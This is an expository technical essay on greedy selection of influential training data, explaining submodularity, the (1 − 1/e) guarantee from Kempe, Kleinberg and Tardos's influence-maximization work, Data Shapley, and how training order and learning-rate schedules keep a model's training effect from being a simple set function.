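# Greedy selection of influential training data and the (1 − 1/e) guarantee

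## Two selection problems and the vocabulary they share

Influence maximization, a problem from the study of social networks, is the task of choosing the k people in a network whose early adoption of a product or idea will lead the most other people to adopt it. Training-data selection, a problem from machine learning, is the task of choosing from a large pool the k examples, documents or data sources that most change how a trained model behaves. Both involve finding the best small subset of a large pool, with far too many subsets to try one by one. In 2003, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* that a simple rule, adding one person at a time and always choosing the person who helps most at that point, reaches at least about 63% of the best possible spread. Researchers who select training data use the same rule, and some of them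 also invoke the guarantee. Whether it applies to their problem depends on how the effects of different pieces of data combine.

### From viral marketing to training data

The network problem came out of marketing. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson objected that direct marketing treated every customer as deciding alone. It therefore missed a customer's network value, their term for the profit from other people whom the customer leads to buy, directly or through others. Their example was Hotmail, a free email service that grew from zero to 12 million users in 18 months on a tiny advertising budget, because every message its users sent also advertised the service. They used 2.8 million film ratings from a recommendation site to model who influences whom, then searched for the set of customers to target that would raise expected profit most. Their follow-up,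 *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, studied sites where customers review products and advise one another, and greatly reduced the computation.

Kempe and colleagues ignored prices and profits and fixed the number of people to target at k. Adoption spreads from neighbour to neighbour by chance, so they wrote σ(A) for the expected number of adopters at the end of the process if the people in set A adopt at the start. The task is to find the set of k people with the largest σ. This is NP-hard in the models they studied, which means that no known efficient method always finds the best set.

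A similar question arises about training data. *Small edits, large models* (2026) found that 125 Wikipedia edits on animal welfare, made by a small group of volunteers, measurably shifted language models' behaviour on the topics the edits addressed, with no spillover to unrelated ones. If so few documents can matter, a developer may want to know which matter most. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, put the selection problem in a form very close to the network one. A developer has an existing model and a pool of N candidate examples. For each subset S, u(S) is the improvement from training the model further on S, combined over several tasks. The developer wants the subset with the highest u that fits the budget.

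Trying every subset is impractical even when each trial takes almost no time. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that checking every 10-member subset of 100 observations would take roughly 200 days at a millionth of a second each, and that checking every 11-member subset would take about four and a half years. Trials take much longer for a trained model, because each one is a training run.

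### Set functions and diminishing returns

Both σ and u are meant to be set functions. A set function is a rule that gives one number to each subset of a fixed pool, whatever the order of its members. A small coverage example is enough to show the properties that matter. Suppose that document A states facts 1, 2, 3 and 4, document B states facts 3, 4 and 5, and document C states facts 6 and 7. Let f(S) be the number of different facts that the documents in S state between them. (For the network version, read the letters as people and the numbers as the acquaintances they would win over.)

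| Subset S | Facts covered | f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| C | 6, 7 | 2 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 6 |
| B and C | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| A, B and C | all seven | 7 |

The marginal gain of an element v, given a set S, is the change in value from adding v to S: f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S). Document B has a marginal gain of 3 when the set is empty, but only 1 once the set includes document A, because A already contains facts 3 and 4.

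A set function is monotone if adding an element never lowers its value. The coverage function is monotone, since adding a document never removes a fact already covered. A set function is additive if its value on any set is the sum of the members' separate values. The coverage function is not additive, since the separate values here sum to 9 but the three documents together cover only 7 facts.

Diminishing returns are what the 63% result needs, and the technical name for them is submodularity. A set function f is submodular if

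f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

for every pair of sets S ⊆ T and every element v outside T. In words, an element's marginal gain never rises as the set it joins grows. Every coverage function has this property, and the proof takes one step: a fact that v would add to the larger set T is missing from T, so it is missing from S too, and v would add it there as well.

A supermodular function reverses the inequality, so marginal gains never fall as the set grows. Suppose one document defines a notation and another states a theorem in that notation, and a model can use the theorem only after training on both. Each document is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 1, so whichever document is added second contributes 1 instead of 0. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that a function is submodular exactly when its negative is supermodular, so the label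 can depend on whether the function measures a model's error or the reduction in that error. Additive functions are both submodular and supermodular, and according to *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011), no other set function that gives the empty set a value of 0 is both.

Many set functions fit none of these descriptions. Redundancy means that a joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and complementarity means that it is larger. One pool of data can contain both. Zhang and colleagues found substantial complementarity between skill domains in a pool of instruction-following data, and redundancy within domains.

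### The target function and the group effect

The network problem maximizes a head count, while in training the researcher chooses the number to maximize. The target function takes the parameters of a trained model, θ, and returns a number, φ(θ), that represents the model behaviour of interest. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the loss on a held-out example (a measure of the model's error there), the average loss over a validation set, and the likelihood of a correct answer to some task. Another option is the rate at which a model gives a particular kind of response. If the target function is a loss, a selector who wants improvement counts the fall in loss as the gain.

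The group effect is the change in the target function when a whole set of examples is added to or removed from training. For a set S removed from training data D, it is φ(θ trained on D without S) − φ(θ trained on D). For an addition, the first term is φ(θ trained on D together with S). Groups need separate attention because the effects of single examples can be misleading about the effect of the group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes a cluster of similar points in which removing any one would barely change the model, but removing all of them would change it a good deal. The groups of interest in that paper were often natural ones, such as everything one crowdworker wrote or everything from one data source.

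### Adding, removing and crediting

Work on influential data has three aims that are easy to confuse: finding the examples most worth adding to training, finding the examples whose removal would change the model most, and giving each example a fair share of the credit for what the model can do. The answers differ even for just the three documents in the table.

Starting from nothing, the best pair to add is A and C, which together cover six facts. Starting from all three documents, the most damaging pair to remove is A and B, because removing them leaves only two facts covered, while removing A and C leaves three.

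The usual tool for assigning credit is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, called Data Shapley when the players are training examples. To compute a document's Shapley value, one averages its marginal gain over the subsets of each size that lack it, then averages the results across sizes. For A the averages are 4 when it joins the empty set, 3 when it joins one other document and 2 when it joins both, so its Shapley value is 3. B and C each get 2. These values add up to 7, the gain from all three documents together, but B and C are tied even though C adds twice as much as B to a set that already contains A.

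Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) find the same defect in real selection tasks in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*. Two examples with equal credit can have different strengths, so selecting by credit can gather examples with the same strengths, and sometimes does no better than selecting at random. This happens because a pool of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and n credit scores cannot record the value of every subset. Quite different value functions can therefore yield identical scores. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves that taking the k examples with the highest Shapley values does give the best subset when the value function is a monotone transformation of an additive function. For such functions, the ranking of examples does not depend on which others are selected.

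Other work studies removal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, look for the set of at most k training examples whose removal most increases a chosen target function. Konrad and Kuschnig do the same for quantities such as a regression coefficient, which can show whether a published economic finding depends on a few observations. These results don't identify which new data to acquire. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, treat removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture as separate questions, and argue that an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about another. A document's effect can also change during training, since documents that helped a model form an ability may add little once the model has it.

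### Two procedures called "greedy"

The rule in the 2003 theorem is the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the element with the largest marginal gain and recomputes the gains at each step. Top-k selection scores every element once and takes the k highest. The two methods agree when the function is additive, but they differ in the coverage example. Both take A first. The greedy algorithm then takes C, because C adds two new facts and B adds only one, and finishes with six facts. Top-k selection takes B, because B scored 3 alone, and finishes with five.

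Papers on training data call both procedures "greedy", and the network literature is not much more consistent. Hu and colleagues use "greedy heuristic" for the version that scores each example once and "adaptive greedy" for the one that recomputes the scores. *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* (2026), a paper on the network problem, distinguishes "sequential" greedy selection from "batched" selection, which picks several people using one set of scores. Domingos and Richardson used "greedy search" for a different procedure, which passes repeatedly through the customer list and keeps anyone who raises profit.

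| Work | Scores reused for several picks | Scores recomputed after each pick |
|---|---|---|
| Domingos and Richardson | single pass | hill-climbing search |
| Hu and colleagues | greedy heuristic | adaptive greedy algorithm |
| Tian and colleagues | top-m heuristic | greedy algorithm |
| *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* | batched greedy | sequential greedy |

The choice affects both the quality of the selection and the running time. When Domingos and Richardson simulated offers of free or discounted films, the single pass earned significantly less than the methods that took earlier picks into account. In an advertising scenario, hill-climbing took 14 hours, while their looser "greedy search" earned nearly the same profit in 6.7 minutes.

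Top-k selection of training data can fail badly. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reports a test on a pool that mixed GSM8K (school mathematics problems) with Dolly (general instructions). In each of three runs, top-k selection by estimated influence chose 1,000 mathematics problems and no general instructions. Even on the mathematics test, the resulting models scored 0.263, compared with 0.389 for models trained on a random selection. Part of the damage came from the chosen problems all being of similar length. Stratified selection, which spreads the picks across preset groups, recovered much of the loss. The experiment is therefore evidence against ignoring overlap, but not yet for the greedy algorithm. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does use the greedy algorithm to avoid redundant documents and cites the 63%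 guarantee for it, but the function it maximizes is a computable stand-in for the model's actual behaviour.

### Four premises

Kempe and colleagues could apply the greedy algorithm's guarantee because the spread of adoption meets four conditions. To apply it to the actual effect of training data, one would have to show that this effect meets the same four conditions.

1. The objective is a set function. In the network, σ(A) depends only on who is in A. A model's behaviour may also depend on the order in which it met its training examples and on random choices made during training.

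2. Its marginal gains can be estimated. Kempe and colleagues simulate the spread many times and average the results, to whatever accuracy they need. The direct way to measure the gain from one more training example is to train the model again.

3. It is monotone. One more early adopter never lowers the expected spread in their models, but a mislabelled example can make a trained model worse. Even in marketing this premise depends on what one counts. Domingos and Richardson subtracted the cost of each offer, and targeting every customer lost money in all of their scenarios.

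4. It is submodular. Near-duplicate documents fit the pattern of diminishing returns. A definition and the theorem that depends on it do not, and a single such pair in the pool is enough to break the inequality.

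## What Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved

The 63% guarantee rests on a general theorem about set functions that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978. In 2003 Kempe and colleagues showed that the expected spread σ meets the theorem's conditions in two widely studied models of adoption. They also showed that a seemingly small change to one of these models removes the guarantee entirely.

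### The greedy theorem

Suppose that a set function f is monotone and submodular and never takes a negative value. Let S* be a set of k elements with the highest value that any k elements can have, and let Sₖ be the greedy algorithm's set after k picks. Then

f(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · f(S*).

The factor in front of f(S*) is 75% for k = 2, about 67% for k = 5 and about 65% for k = 10. It falls as k grows but stays above 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%), where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of the natural logarithm.

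The proof tracks the gap between the current set's value and the best value. Adding all k members of S* to the current set would close the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it, and the greedy algorithm picks an element at least as good as that one. Let Sᵢ be the greedy set after i picks, and let v₁, …, vₖ be the members of S*.

1. f(S*) ≤ f(Sᵢ ∪ S*). This is monotonicity: adding the greedy picks to the best set cannot lower its value.

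2. f(Sᵢ ∪ S*) equals f(Sᵢ) plus the gains that v₁, …, vₖ make as they join Sᵢ one after another. This is bookkeeping, but it needs f to be a set function. If the value of the final set depended on the order in which its members arrived, the gains would not have to add up to f(Sᵢ ∪ S*).

3. Each of those gains is at most f(Sᵢ ∪ {vⱼ}) − f(Sᵢ), the gain that vⱼ would make by joining Sᵢ alone. This is submodularity, because in line 2 vⱼ joins a set that already contains Sᵢ.

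4. Each gain in line 3 is at most f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ), because the greedy algorithm picks the element with the largest gain. An algorithm that misjudges the gains may pick something else, so this line needs accurate marginal gains.

Together the four lines give

f(S*) − f(Sᵢ) ≤ k · (f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ)).

The left side is the gap before the next pick, and the bracket on the right is how much that pick shrinks it. So each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap, and after k picks at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains. This fraction is at most 1/e, because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). The original gap is f(S*) − f(∅), which is at most f(S*) because f is never negative. The final gap is therefore at most f(S*)/e, and the theorem follows.

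Each of the four premises from the previous section appears here on its own line. Later papers relax line 3 most often, replacing it with a weaker inequality that the submodularity ratio measures.

The same argument gives a stronger guarantee if greedy selection continues past k picks. After ℓ picks, the greedy set falls short of the best k-element set by at most e^(−ℓ/k) of that set's value. A greedy set of 2k elements therefore reaches at least 86% of the best k-element set's value, and one of 5k elements reaches at least 99%.

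### A case where greedy does as badly as the theorem allows

This example uses three documents that are not in the earlier table. Document A states facts 1, 2, 3 and 4, document B states facts 5, 6, 7 and 8, and document C states facts 1, 2, 5 and 6. The budget is two documents, and the value of a set is again the number of facts it covers.

The best pair is A and B, which covers all eight facts. On the first pick, all three documents tie at four facts. If the greedy algorithm picks C, then A would add only facts 3 and 4, and B would add only facts 7 and 8. The algorithm therefore finishes with six of the eight facts, or 75%, which equals 1 − (1 − 1/2)². Every inequality in the proof holds with equality here, because the first pick halves the gap from eight to four and the second halves it to two.

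The greedy algorithm can fall short even without an unlucky tie. If we replace each fact with 100 separate facts and give C one extra fact of its own, C covers 401 facts while A and B cover 400 each. The greedy algorithm must then start with C, and it ends with 601 facts, whereas the best possible choice covers 800.

Similar examples exist for larger budgets. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020) note in *Limitations of Greed* that the greedy algorithm's guarantee of 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k cannot be improved for coverage problems.

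An algorithm can have a better guarantee than greedy, but only by doing more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a family of methods that try every possible starting set of q elements and complete each one greedily. With q = 0 this is the ordinary greedy algorithm. With q = 1 and a budget of ten elements, the guarantee rises from about 65% to about 69%, but the method takes roughly n times as much computation for a pool of n elements. Their main result is that no algorithm limited to the same order of computation can guarantee more. This limit follows from the number of sets an algorithm can evaluate, so it does not depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

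### Two models of spread

To use the theorem, Kempe and colleagues needed a precise model of how adoption spreads, and they worked mainly with two. In both, anyone who adopts remains an adopter, and the process ends after the first step with no new adoptions.

In the Independent Cascade model, each link from a person v to a neighbour w has a probability. When v adopts, v gets one chance to persuade w and succeeds with that probability, regardless of what has happened before.

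In the Linear Threshold model, each neighbour of a person v has a weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. Person v also has a threshold, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and adopts once the total weight of the neighbours who have adopted reaches that threshold. The threshold is random because the marketer doesn't know how easily each person is persuaded.

The spread is clearly monotone in both models, but submodularity is harder to prove. The gain from adding v to a set A is the difference between two expected values. Each is an average over a long chain of random events and has no simple formula.

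### Flipping the coins in advance

For cascades, Kempe and colleagues got round this by settling all the random events before the process starts. Whether v wins over w depends on one coin flip, and it makes no difference whether that flip happens when v adopts or in advance. A link is live if its coin came up as a success and blocked if it did not. A person then adopts exactly when a path of live links connects some member of the starting set to them.

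For example, in a network of three people, U and V each have a link to W. Each link succeeds independently with probability 1/2, so there are four equally likely outcomes.

| Coin flips | Reached from U | Reached from V | Gain from V alone | Gain from V after U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both links live | U, W | V, W | 2 | 1 |
| only U's link live | U, W | V | 1 | 1 |
| only V's link live | U | V, W | 2 | 2 |
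| neither link live | U | V | 1 | 1 |
| average | | | 1.5 | 1.25 |

In every row, V adds no more after U than it does alone, so the same is true of the averages.

The general proof has the same two steps. Fix one outcome X of all the coin flips. Each person v can then reach a definite set of people along live links, and the number of adopters that a starting set A produces is the size of the union of its members' reachable sets. That is a coverage function, with people in place of documents and the people they can reach in place of facts, so it is submodular. The expected spread is the average over all outcomes:

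σ(A) = Σ Prob(X) · σ_X(A),

where σ_X(A) is the number of adopters under outcome X. The inequality that defines submodularity holds for each σ_X, the probabilities are never negative, and so the inequality survives the averaging.

The argument still holds if some people matter more than others, because weighting people changes their value but not the reachable sets. Kempe and colleagues give the example of a publisher that markets textbooks to college teachers and might weight each teacher by the number of students in the class.

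### One incoming link per person

In the Linear Threshold model, the number of adopters is no longer a submodular function of the starting set once the thresholds are fixed, so drawing all the thresholds in advance, as with the coins, does not work.

To see why, suppose that U and V each have a weight of 1/2 on W in the three-person network. If W's threshold is 0.8, W adopts only when both U and V have adopted. V then adds one adopter (V) when starting alone and two (V and W) when joining U, so returns increase. If W's threshold is 0.3, either U or V is enough, so V adds two adopters alone but only one after U, and returns diminish. Thresholds above and below 1/2 are equally likely, so the two effects cancel exactly and V adds 1.5 adopters on average whether or not U has already adopted.

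To prove that the average is always submodular, Kempe and colleagues found another random process that produces the same distribution of final adopters. In this process, each person keeps at most one incoming link, chosen at random. The chance of keeping a given neighbour's link equals that neighbour's weight, and any remaining probability is the chance of keeping no link. Adoption then spreads along the kept links.

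The two processes give the final set of adopters the same distribution because the adoption probabilities agree at every step. Suppose that v has not yet adopted, that the neighbours who adopted earlier have total weight a, and that neighbours with total weight b have just adopted. In the Linear Threshold model, v's threshold is then equally likely to be anywhere between a and 1, so v adopts at the next step with probability b/(1 − a). In the other process, v has not kept a link from any earlier neighbour, which had probability 1 − a, so the probability that it kept a link from one of the new adopters is also b/(1 − a). Once the links are chosen, the adopters are those reachable from the starting set, so the coverage argument applies as before.

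In both proofs, each person decides at random, before anything spreads, which neighbours to listen to. Kempe and colleagues call the general version the Triggering model and prove that the spread is submodular in every instance of it. The two standard models differ only in how people decide. In the Independent Cascade model, a person decides about each neighbour separately, while in the Linear Threshold model, a person listens to at most one neighbour.

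### Why there is an ε in the guarantee

The paper's formal result is slightly weaker than the 1978 theorem. It guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e − ε of the best spread, where ε is any positive number chosen in advance. The ε is needed because line 4 of the proof assumes exact marginal gains, and no efficient method for computing σ(A) exactly was known in 2003. Later work showed that computing it is #P-complete in both models, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

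Simulation avoids this problem. Kempe and colleagues show that averaging over a number of runs proportional to (n²/ε²) · ln(1/δ), where n is the number of people in the network, gives an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Small errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee only slightly.

*Algorithmic Design for Competitive Influence Maximization Problems* (2014) calculates how small the estimation errors must be in a version of the problem where a competitor has already chosen its early adopters. Each estimate the greedy algorithm uses must be off by no more than ε/(2k) times the best possible spread. Each pick compares two estimates, so it can lose at most ε/k times that spread, and k picks can lose at most ε times that spread.

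In practice people run far fewer simulations than such formulas require. *gIM* (2020), a paper on a fast implementation for graphics processors, points out that the 2003 paper suggested 10,000 simulations per estimate without formally analyzing how many the guarantee needs, and that several later papers adopted the same number. With 10,000 people, a budget of 30 and ε = 0.1, the formula in *Algorithmic Design for Competitive Influence Maximization Problems* requires at least 16 million. That number is enough for the guarantee but may be more than necessary. Kempe and colleagues report that 10,000 runs gave results about as good as 300,000 or more, so the usual practice has good empirical support, although the proof does not cover it.

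Simulation also takes a lot of computation. *Influence Maximization* (2014) gives the original method's running time as on the order of k · m · n · r, where k is the number of picks, n the number of candidates per pick, r the number of simulations per candidate and m the number of links to check in each simulation. Picking 30 people from 10,000, with 10,000 simulations per candidate, requires about three billion simulated cascades. Lazy evaluation avoids many of them by skipping candidates whose earlier gains were too small.

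### Why no efficient algorithm does better for cascades

The coverage problem is a special case of choosing early adopters for a cascade, so the limit on efficient algorithms for coverage applies here too, even to algorithms that exploit the structure of the network. Given a list of documents and the facts they state, we can build a network with one person for each document and a large group of people for each fact. Each document's person is linked to everyone in the groups for its facts, and every link succeeds with probability 1. Choosing k early adopters to reach the most people is then the same problem as choosing k documents to cover the most facts, except that the k adopters also count as people reached, which is negligible when the groups are large.

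Feige had already proved that coverage is NP-hard to approximate to within any factor better than 1 − 1/e. Kempe and colleagues extended this result to the Independent Cascade model in the 2015 journal version of their paper. An efficient algorithm with a better guarantee would imply P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt this, because it would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

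The construction uses one-way links, and the guarantee can improve without them. According to Schoenebeck and colleagues, Khanna and Lucier showed that in networks where influence runs equally in both directions, the greedy algorithm beats 1 − 1/e in the Independent Cascade model by an amount that does not shrink as k grows. Schoenebeck and colleagues proved that no such improvement exists for these networks in the Linear Threshold model. The greedy algorithm does beat 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k there, but only by an amount that vanishes as k grows.

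For the Linear Threshold model, it is less clear that 63% is the best an efficient algorithm can guarantee. In 2015 Kempe and colleagues knew of no result that ruled out a guarantee very close to 100%. By 2020, according to Schoenebeck and colleagues, it had been proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a certain fixed fraction below 100% unless P = NP. That result does not rule out an efficient algorithm with a better guarantee than greedy selection.

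### Fixed thresholds and the order of attempts

Both standard models make specific assumptions about how people respond to their neighbours, and the paper examines what happens when these are loosened. In the general Threshold model, the pressure on a person v can be any monotone function f_v of the set of neighbours who have adopted, not just a sum of weights. If f_v has no further restriction, or if the thresholds are fixed rather than random, it is NP-hard to approximate the best spread to within a factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 that factor is about 4,000, so guaranteeing even one four-thousandth of the best spread is NP-hard.

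The proof takes the coverage network, whose people stand for documents and facts, and adds a very large crowd of people who each adopt only after everyone who stands for a fact has adopted. If some k documents cover all the facts, choosing them makes the whole crowd adopt. Otherwise, the only members of the crowd who adopt are those the marketer chooses directly. An algorithm with any reasonable guarantee could tell these two cases apart, which is NP-hard. The crowd is an extreme case of complementarity, since almost all of the value depends on covering the last fact.

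The three-person network had the same problem when W's threshold was fixed at 0.8. Drawing the threshold uniformly at random removed the problem, because W would sometimes adopt under light pressure and sometimes only under heavy pressure. The guarantee therefore covers a marketer who doesn't know people's thresholds and maximizes the average spread, but not one who knows every threshold and wants the best set for those particular people.

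A more basic problem with general cascades is that the chance that u wins over v can depend on which other neighbours have already tried and failed. When several neighbours adopt in the same step, the order in which they try can therefore matter. Suppose w always succeeds with probability 1/2, while u succeeds with probability 1/2 if it goes first and cannot succeed after w has tried. Then v adopts with probability 3/4 if u goes first, but 1/2 if w does. The expected number of adopters depends on an arbitrary choice of order, so the starting set alone does not determine σ.

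Kempe and colleagues exclude such cases by restricting the model to order-independent cascades, in which v's overall chance of adopting is the same for every order of attempts. Under that condition, the general cascade model and the general threshold model with random thresholds are equivalent, and delaying people's adoptions does not change the distribution of final adopters. Later extensions of the model often lose this property. When two products compete, or when bad opinions spread along with good ones, the outcome depends on which message reaches a person first, so the model has to include timing.

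### From local to global diminishing returns

A natural middle case lies between the two standard models and the intractable general ones. In this case, each person's response has diminishing returns but need not be a sum of weights. Kempe and colleagues conjectured in 2003 that if every f_v is monotone and submodular, then so is σ. They proved this only under a stronger condition, their Decreasing Cascade model, in which a neighbour's chance of success never rises as more neighbours try and fail.

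Even that proof needed a new method, because fixing live links in advance does not always work. Suppose that v has four neighbours, that the first two to try each succeed with probability 1/2, and that any later attempts fail. Two active neighbours then give v a 3/4 chance of adopting, and more add nothing. If live links could reproduce this, v could never have exactly one or two, because some pair of neighbours would then have no live links and would be less likely to succeed than all four together. So v has either no live links, with probability 1/4, or at least three. Each neighbour alone fails with probability 1/2, so its link is not live with that probability. The case with no live links accounts for 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 must be the probability that exactly the other three links are live. There are four such sets of three, so the probabilities add up to at least 5/4, which is impossible.

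Mossel and Roch (2009) proved the full conjecture in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. They compare four runs of the process, which start from a set A, a set B, their overlap and their union. They link the randomness in the four runs so that everyone who adopts in the union run also adopts in the A run or the B run, and everyone who adopts in the overlap run adopts in both the A and B runs. Using the same thresholds in every run guarantees the second property but not the first. Mossel and Roch therefore add the starting sets in stages and, in the last stage, reverse the remaining part of each threshold's range, so that a high threshold becomes a low one. This guarantees both properties, and each run still simulates the process correctly because the reversed thresholds have the same distribution as before.

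The condition is also necessary, in the sense that for any response function without diminishing returns, Mossel and Roch construct a network that uses it and whose total spread is not submodular. They extend the theorem to thresholds that are random but not uniform, provided that the probability of adopting, as a function of the set of active neighbours, still has diminishing returns. Fixed thresholds fail this condition. A person with a fixed threshold of 0.8 adopts with probability 0 below that pressure and 1 above it, so the neighbour who brings the total to the threshold has a larger effect than the ones before. *Higher order monotonicity and submodularity of influence in social networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines a sequence of progressively stricter versions of diminishing returns and proves that each passes from individuals to the whole network, at least in networks without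 loops.

People do not always respond with diminishing returns. Schoenebeck and Tao (2017), in *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, cite studies of online communities, viral marketing and Twitter in which the second neighbour to adopt had, on average, more effect than the first. They then examine response functions in which the second neighbour has more effect than the first but returns diminish from then on. They prove that for any such function, however slight the violation, no constant-factor guarantee is possible unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so the greedy algorithm may still perform well on some networks of this kind. The best strategy may also change, because it is usually better to spread early adopters out when returns diminish, but it can be better to put them close together when returns increase.

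### Other kinds of marketing

Kempe and colleagues also apply their proof technique to the more realistic case where people can abandon a product after adopting it, assuming that everyone draws a new threshold at each time step. They make one copy of the network for each step and let the copies at one step influence those at the next. A copy that adopts the product never reverts, so the earlier results apply to this larger network. The objective becomes the total time people spend as adopters, and the marketer chooses both whom to target and when. It is not always best to target people only at the start.

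In another extension, the marketer divides a budget among several actions, such as advertising and discounts, each of which makes some people more likely, but not certain, to adopt. If every person's response to spending has diminishing returns, a version of the greedy algorithm that spends the budget in small portions comes arbitrarily close to the 1 − 1/e guarantee.

### The experiments

A worst-case guarantee does not show how well an algorithm performs on ordinary problems, so Kempe and colleagues also tested the greedy algorithm on a real network of physicists. It had 10,748 researchers in high-energy theory, with links between about 53,000 pairs who had written papers together. Kempe and colleagues assumed how strongly the researchers influenced each other. They used four settings and chose between 1 and 30 early adopters in each, with 10,000 simulations per estimate.

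Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos compared the greedy algorithm with three simpler methods. One chose the researchers with the most co-author links, another chose those with the shortest average distance to everyone else, and the third chose researchers at random. The first two are top-k scoring methods.

| Setting | Strength of influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Threshold | a co-author's weight is that person's share of a researcher's co-author links | greedy beat the most-linked researchers by about 18% and the most central by over 40% |
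| Weighted cascade | each link succeeds with probability 1 divided by the recipient's number of links | same pattern, with totals about 25% smaller |
| Independent Cascade, 1% | each link succeeds with probability 0.01 | each early adopter won over only about three others; random choice did better than in the settings above |
| Independent Cascade, 10% | each link succeeds with probability 0.1 | random choice overtook both scoring methods beyond 12 early adopters |

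The last setting shows most clearly why overlap matters. One well-chosen researcher reached almost a quarter of the network. Most of the other well-connected researchers were among the people already reached, so adding them gained almost nothing, and both scoring methods stalled at about 2,415 adopters. Random choice started badly but sometimes picked people who had not yet been reached. The greedy algorithm accounted for the first pick's reach and kept finding new people, though each later pick added far fewer than the first.

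These results are good evidence that recomputing gains after each pick is worthwhile when overlap is strong. They do not show how close the greedy algorithm came to the best possible spread, because nobody could compute the best set for a network of this size. They also do not test whether influence really works this way. The simulations that measured success followed the same rules the greedy algorithm used to make its picks, whereas the two scoring methods used only the shape of the network.

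### What the guarantee leaves out

The 63% is a fraction of what the best k people could achieve, not of the whole network. In the setting with 1% links, 30 early adopters reached only about 1% of the researchers, and no other choice of 30 could have reached many more. The count includes the k people the marketer pays to start, so the guarantee for additional adopters is weaker, especially when the spread is small.

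The guarantee also takes the diffusion model as given, including its probabilities or weights. If these values are wrong, the algorithm finds a good set for the wrong network. Kempe and colleagues note that methods for estimating the values from past cascades generally assume that one person's influence on another is the same for every product, which they call a strong assumption. They also wrote in 2015 that models of social influence still needed thorough validation.

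The theorem is about sets and does not rank individuals. In the modified example above, document C covers more facts than A or B and is the best single choice, but the best pair leaves it out. The order in which the greedy algorithm picks people is not a ranking either, because each pick is the best addition to the people already chosen. Someone it never picks may have great influence that overlaps with that of the people it chose.

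## Is the effect of training a function of a set?

The greedy theorem needs an objective with exactly one value for each subset. But a training run also needs an order for the examples, a number of repetitions, a random seed, a learning-rate schedule (the planned size of each step), a number of steps and a starting model. Changing any of these can change the final model even if the examples stay the same. The effect of training on S therefore has no single value until we specify how to handle these settings.

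### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, and each training step moves the weight halfway to the current example. The pool contains two examples, 1 and 3.

| Training run | Path of the weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 0 → 0.5 → 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 3, then 1 | 0 → 1.5 → 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1, then 3 twice | 0 → 0.5 → 1.75 → 2.375 | 2.375 |
| 1, then 3, starting from 4 | 4 → 2.5 → 2.75 | 2.75 |
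| 1, then 3, with a second step of only a quarter | 0 → 0.5 → 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 3, then 1, with a second step of only a quarter | 0 → 1.5 → 1.375 | 1.375 |

With two half-steps, the final weight is half the last example plus a quarter of the first example plus a quarter of the starting weight. The schedule also affects which order is better. If a higher final weight is better, 3 should come last when both steps go halfway, but first when the second step goes only a quarter of the way.

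Real training has a similar structure. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the fact that AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, makes the final weights a weighted average of all the updates during training. If αᵢ is the learning rate at step i times a constant called the weight decay, update i has the share

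cᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − αᵢ₊₁) · (1 − αᵢ₊₂) · … · (1 − α_T),

where T is the last step. Setting every α to 1/2 gives the shares in the one-weight model. In a real network, the order also changes the updates themselves, because each one depends on what the model has already learned. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives the example of data that helps a model learn "dog" early in training but later makes it harder for the model to tell a poodle from a terrier.

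### Order effects in language models

Bergsma and colleagues measured how the position of data in training affects the result. For each of several learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix rich in code. Each model received the code mix in a different tenth of training, and the final loss on code depended on where it went. One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. Under that schedule, the loss was lowest when the code mix came before the cut, although developers commonly save their best data for the end.

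Training on mathematics problems at the end of pretraining greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter model in Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, but did not help the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this phase lasted only about three steps in the larger model, with a learning rate that was falling to zero, so the problems had almost no effect on its weights. This may explain the difference, though the larger model may also have had less to learn from the problems.

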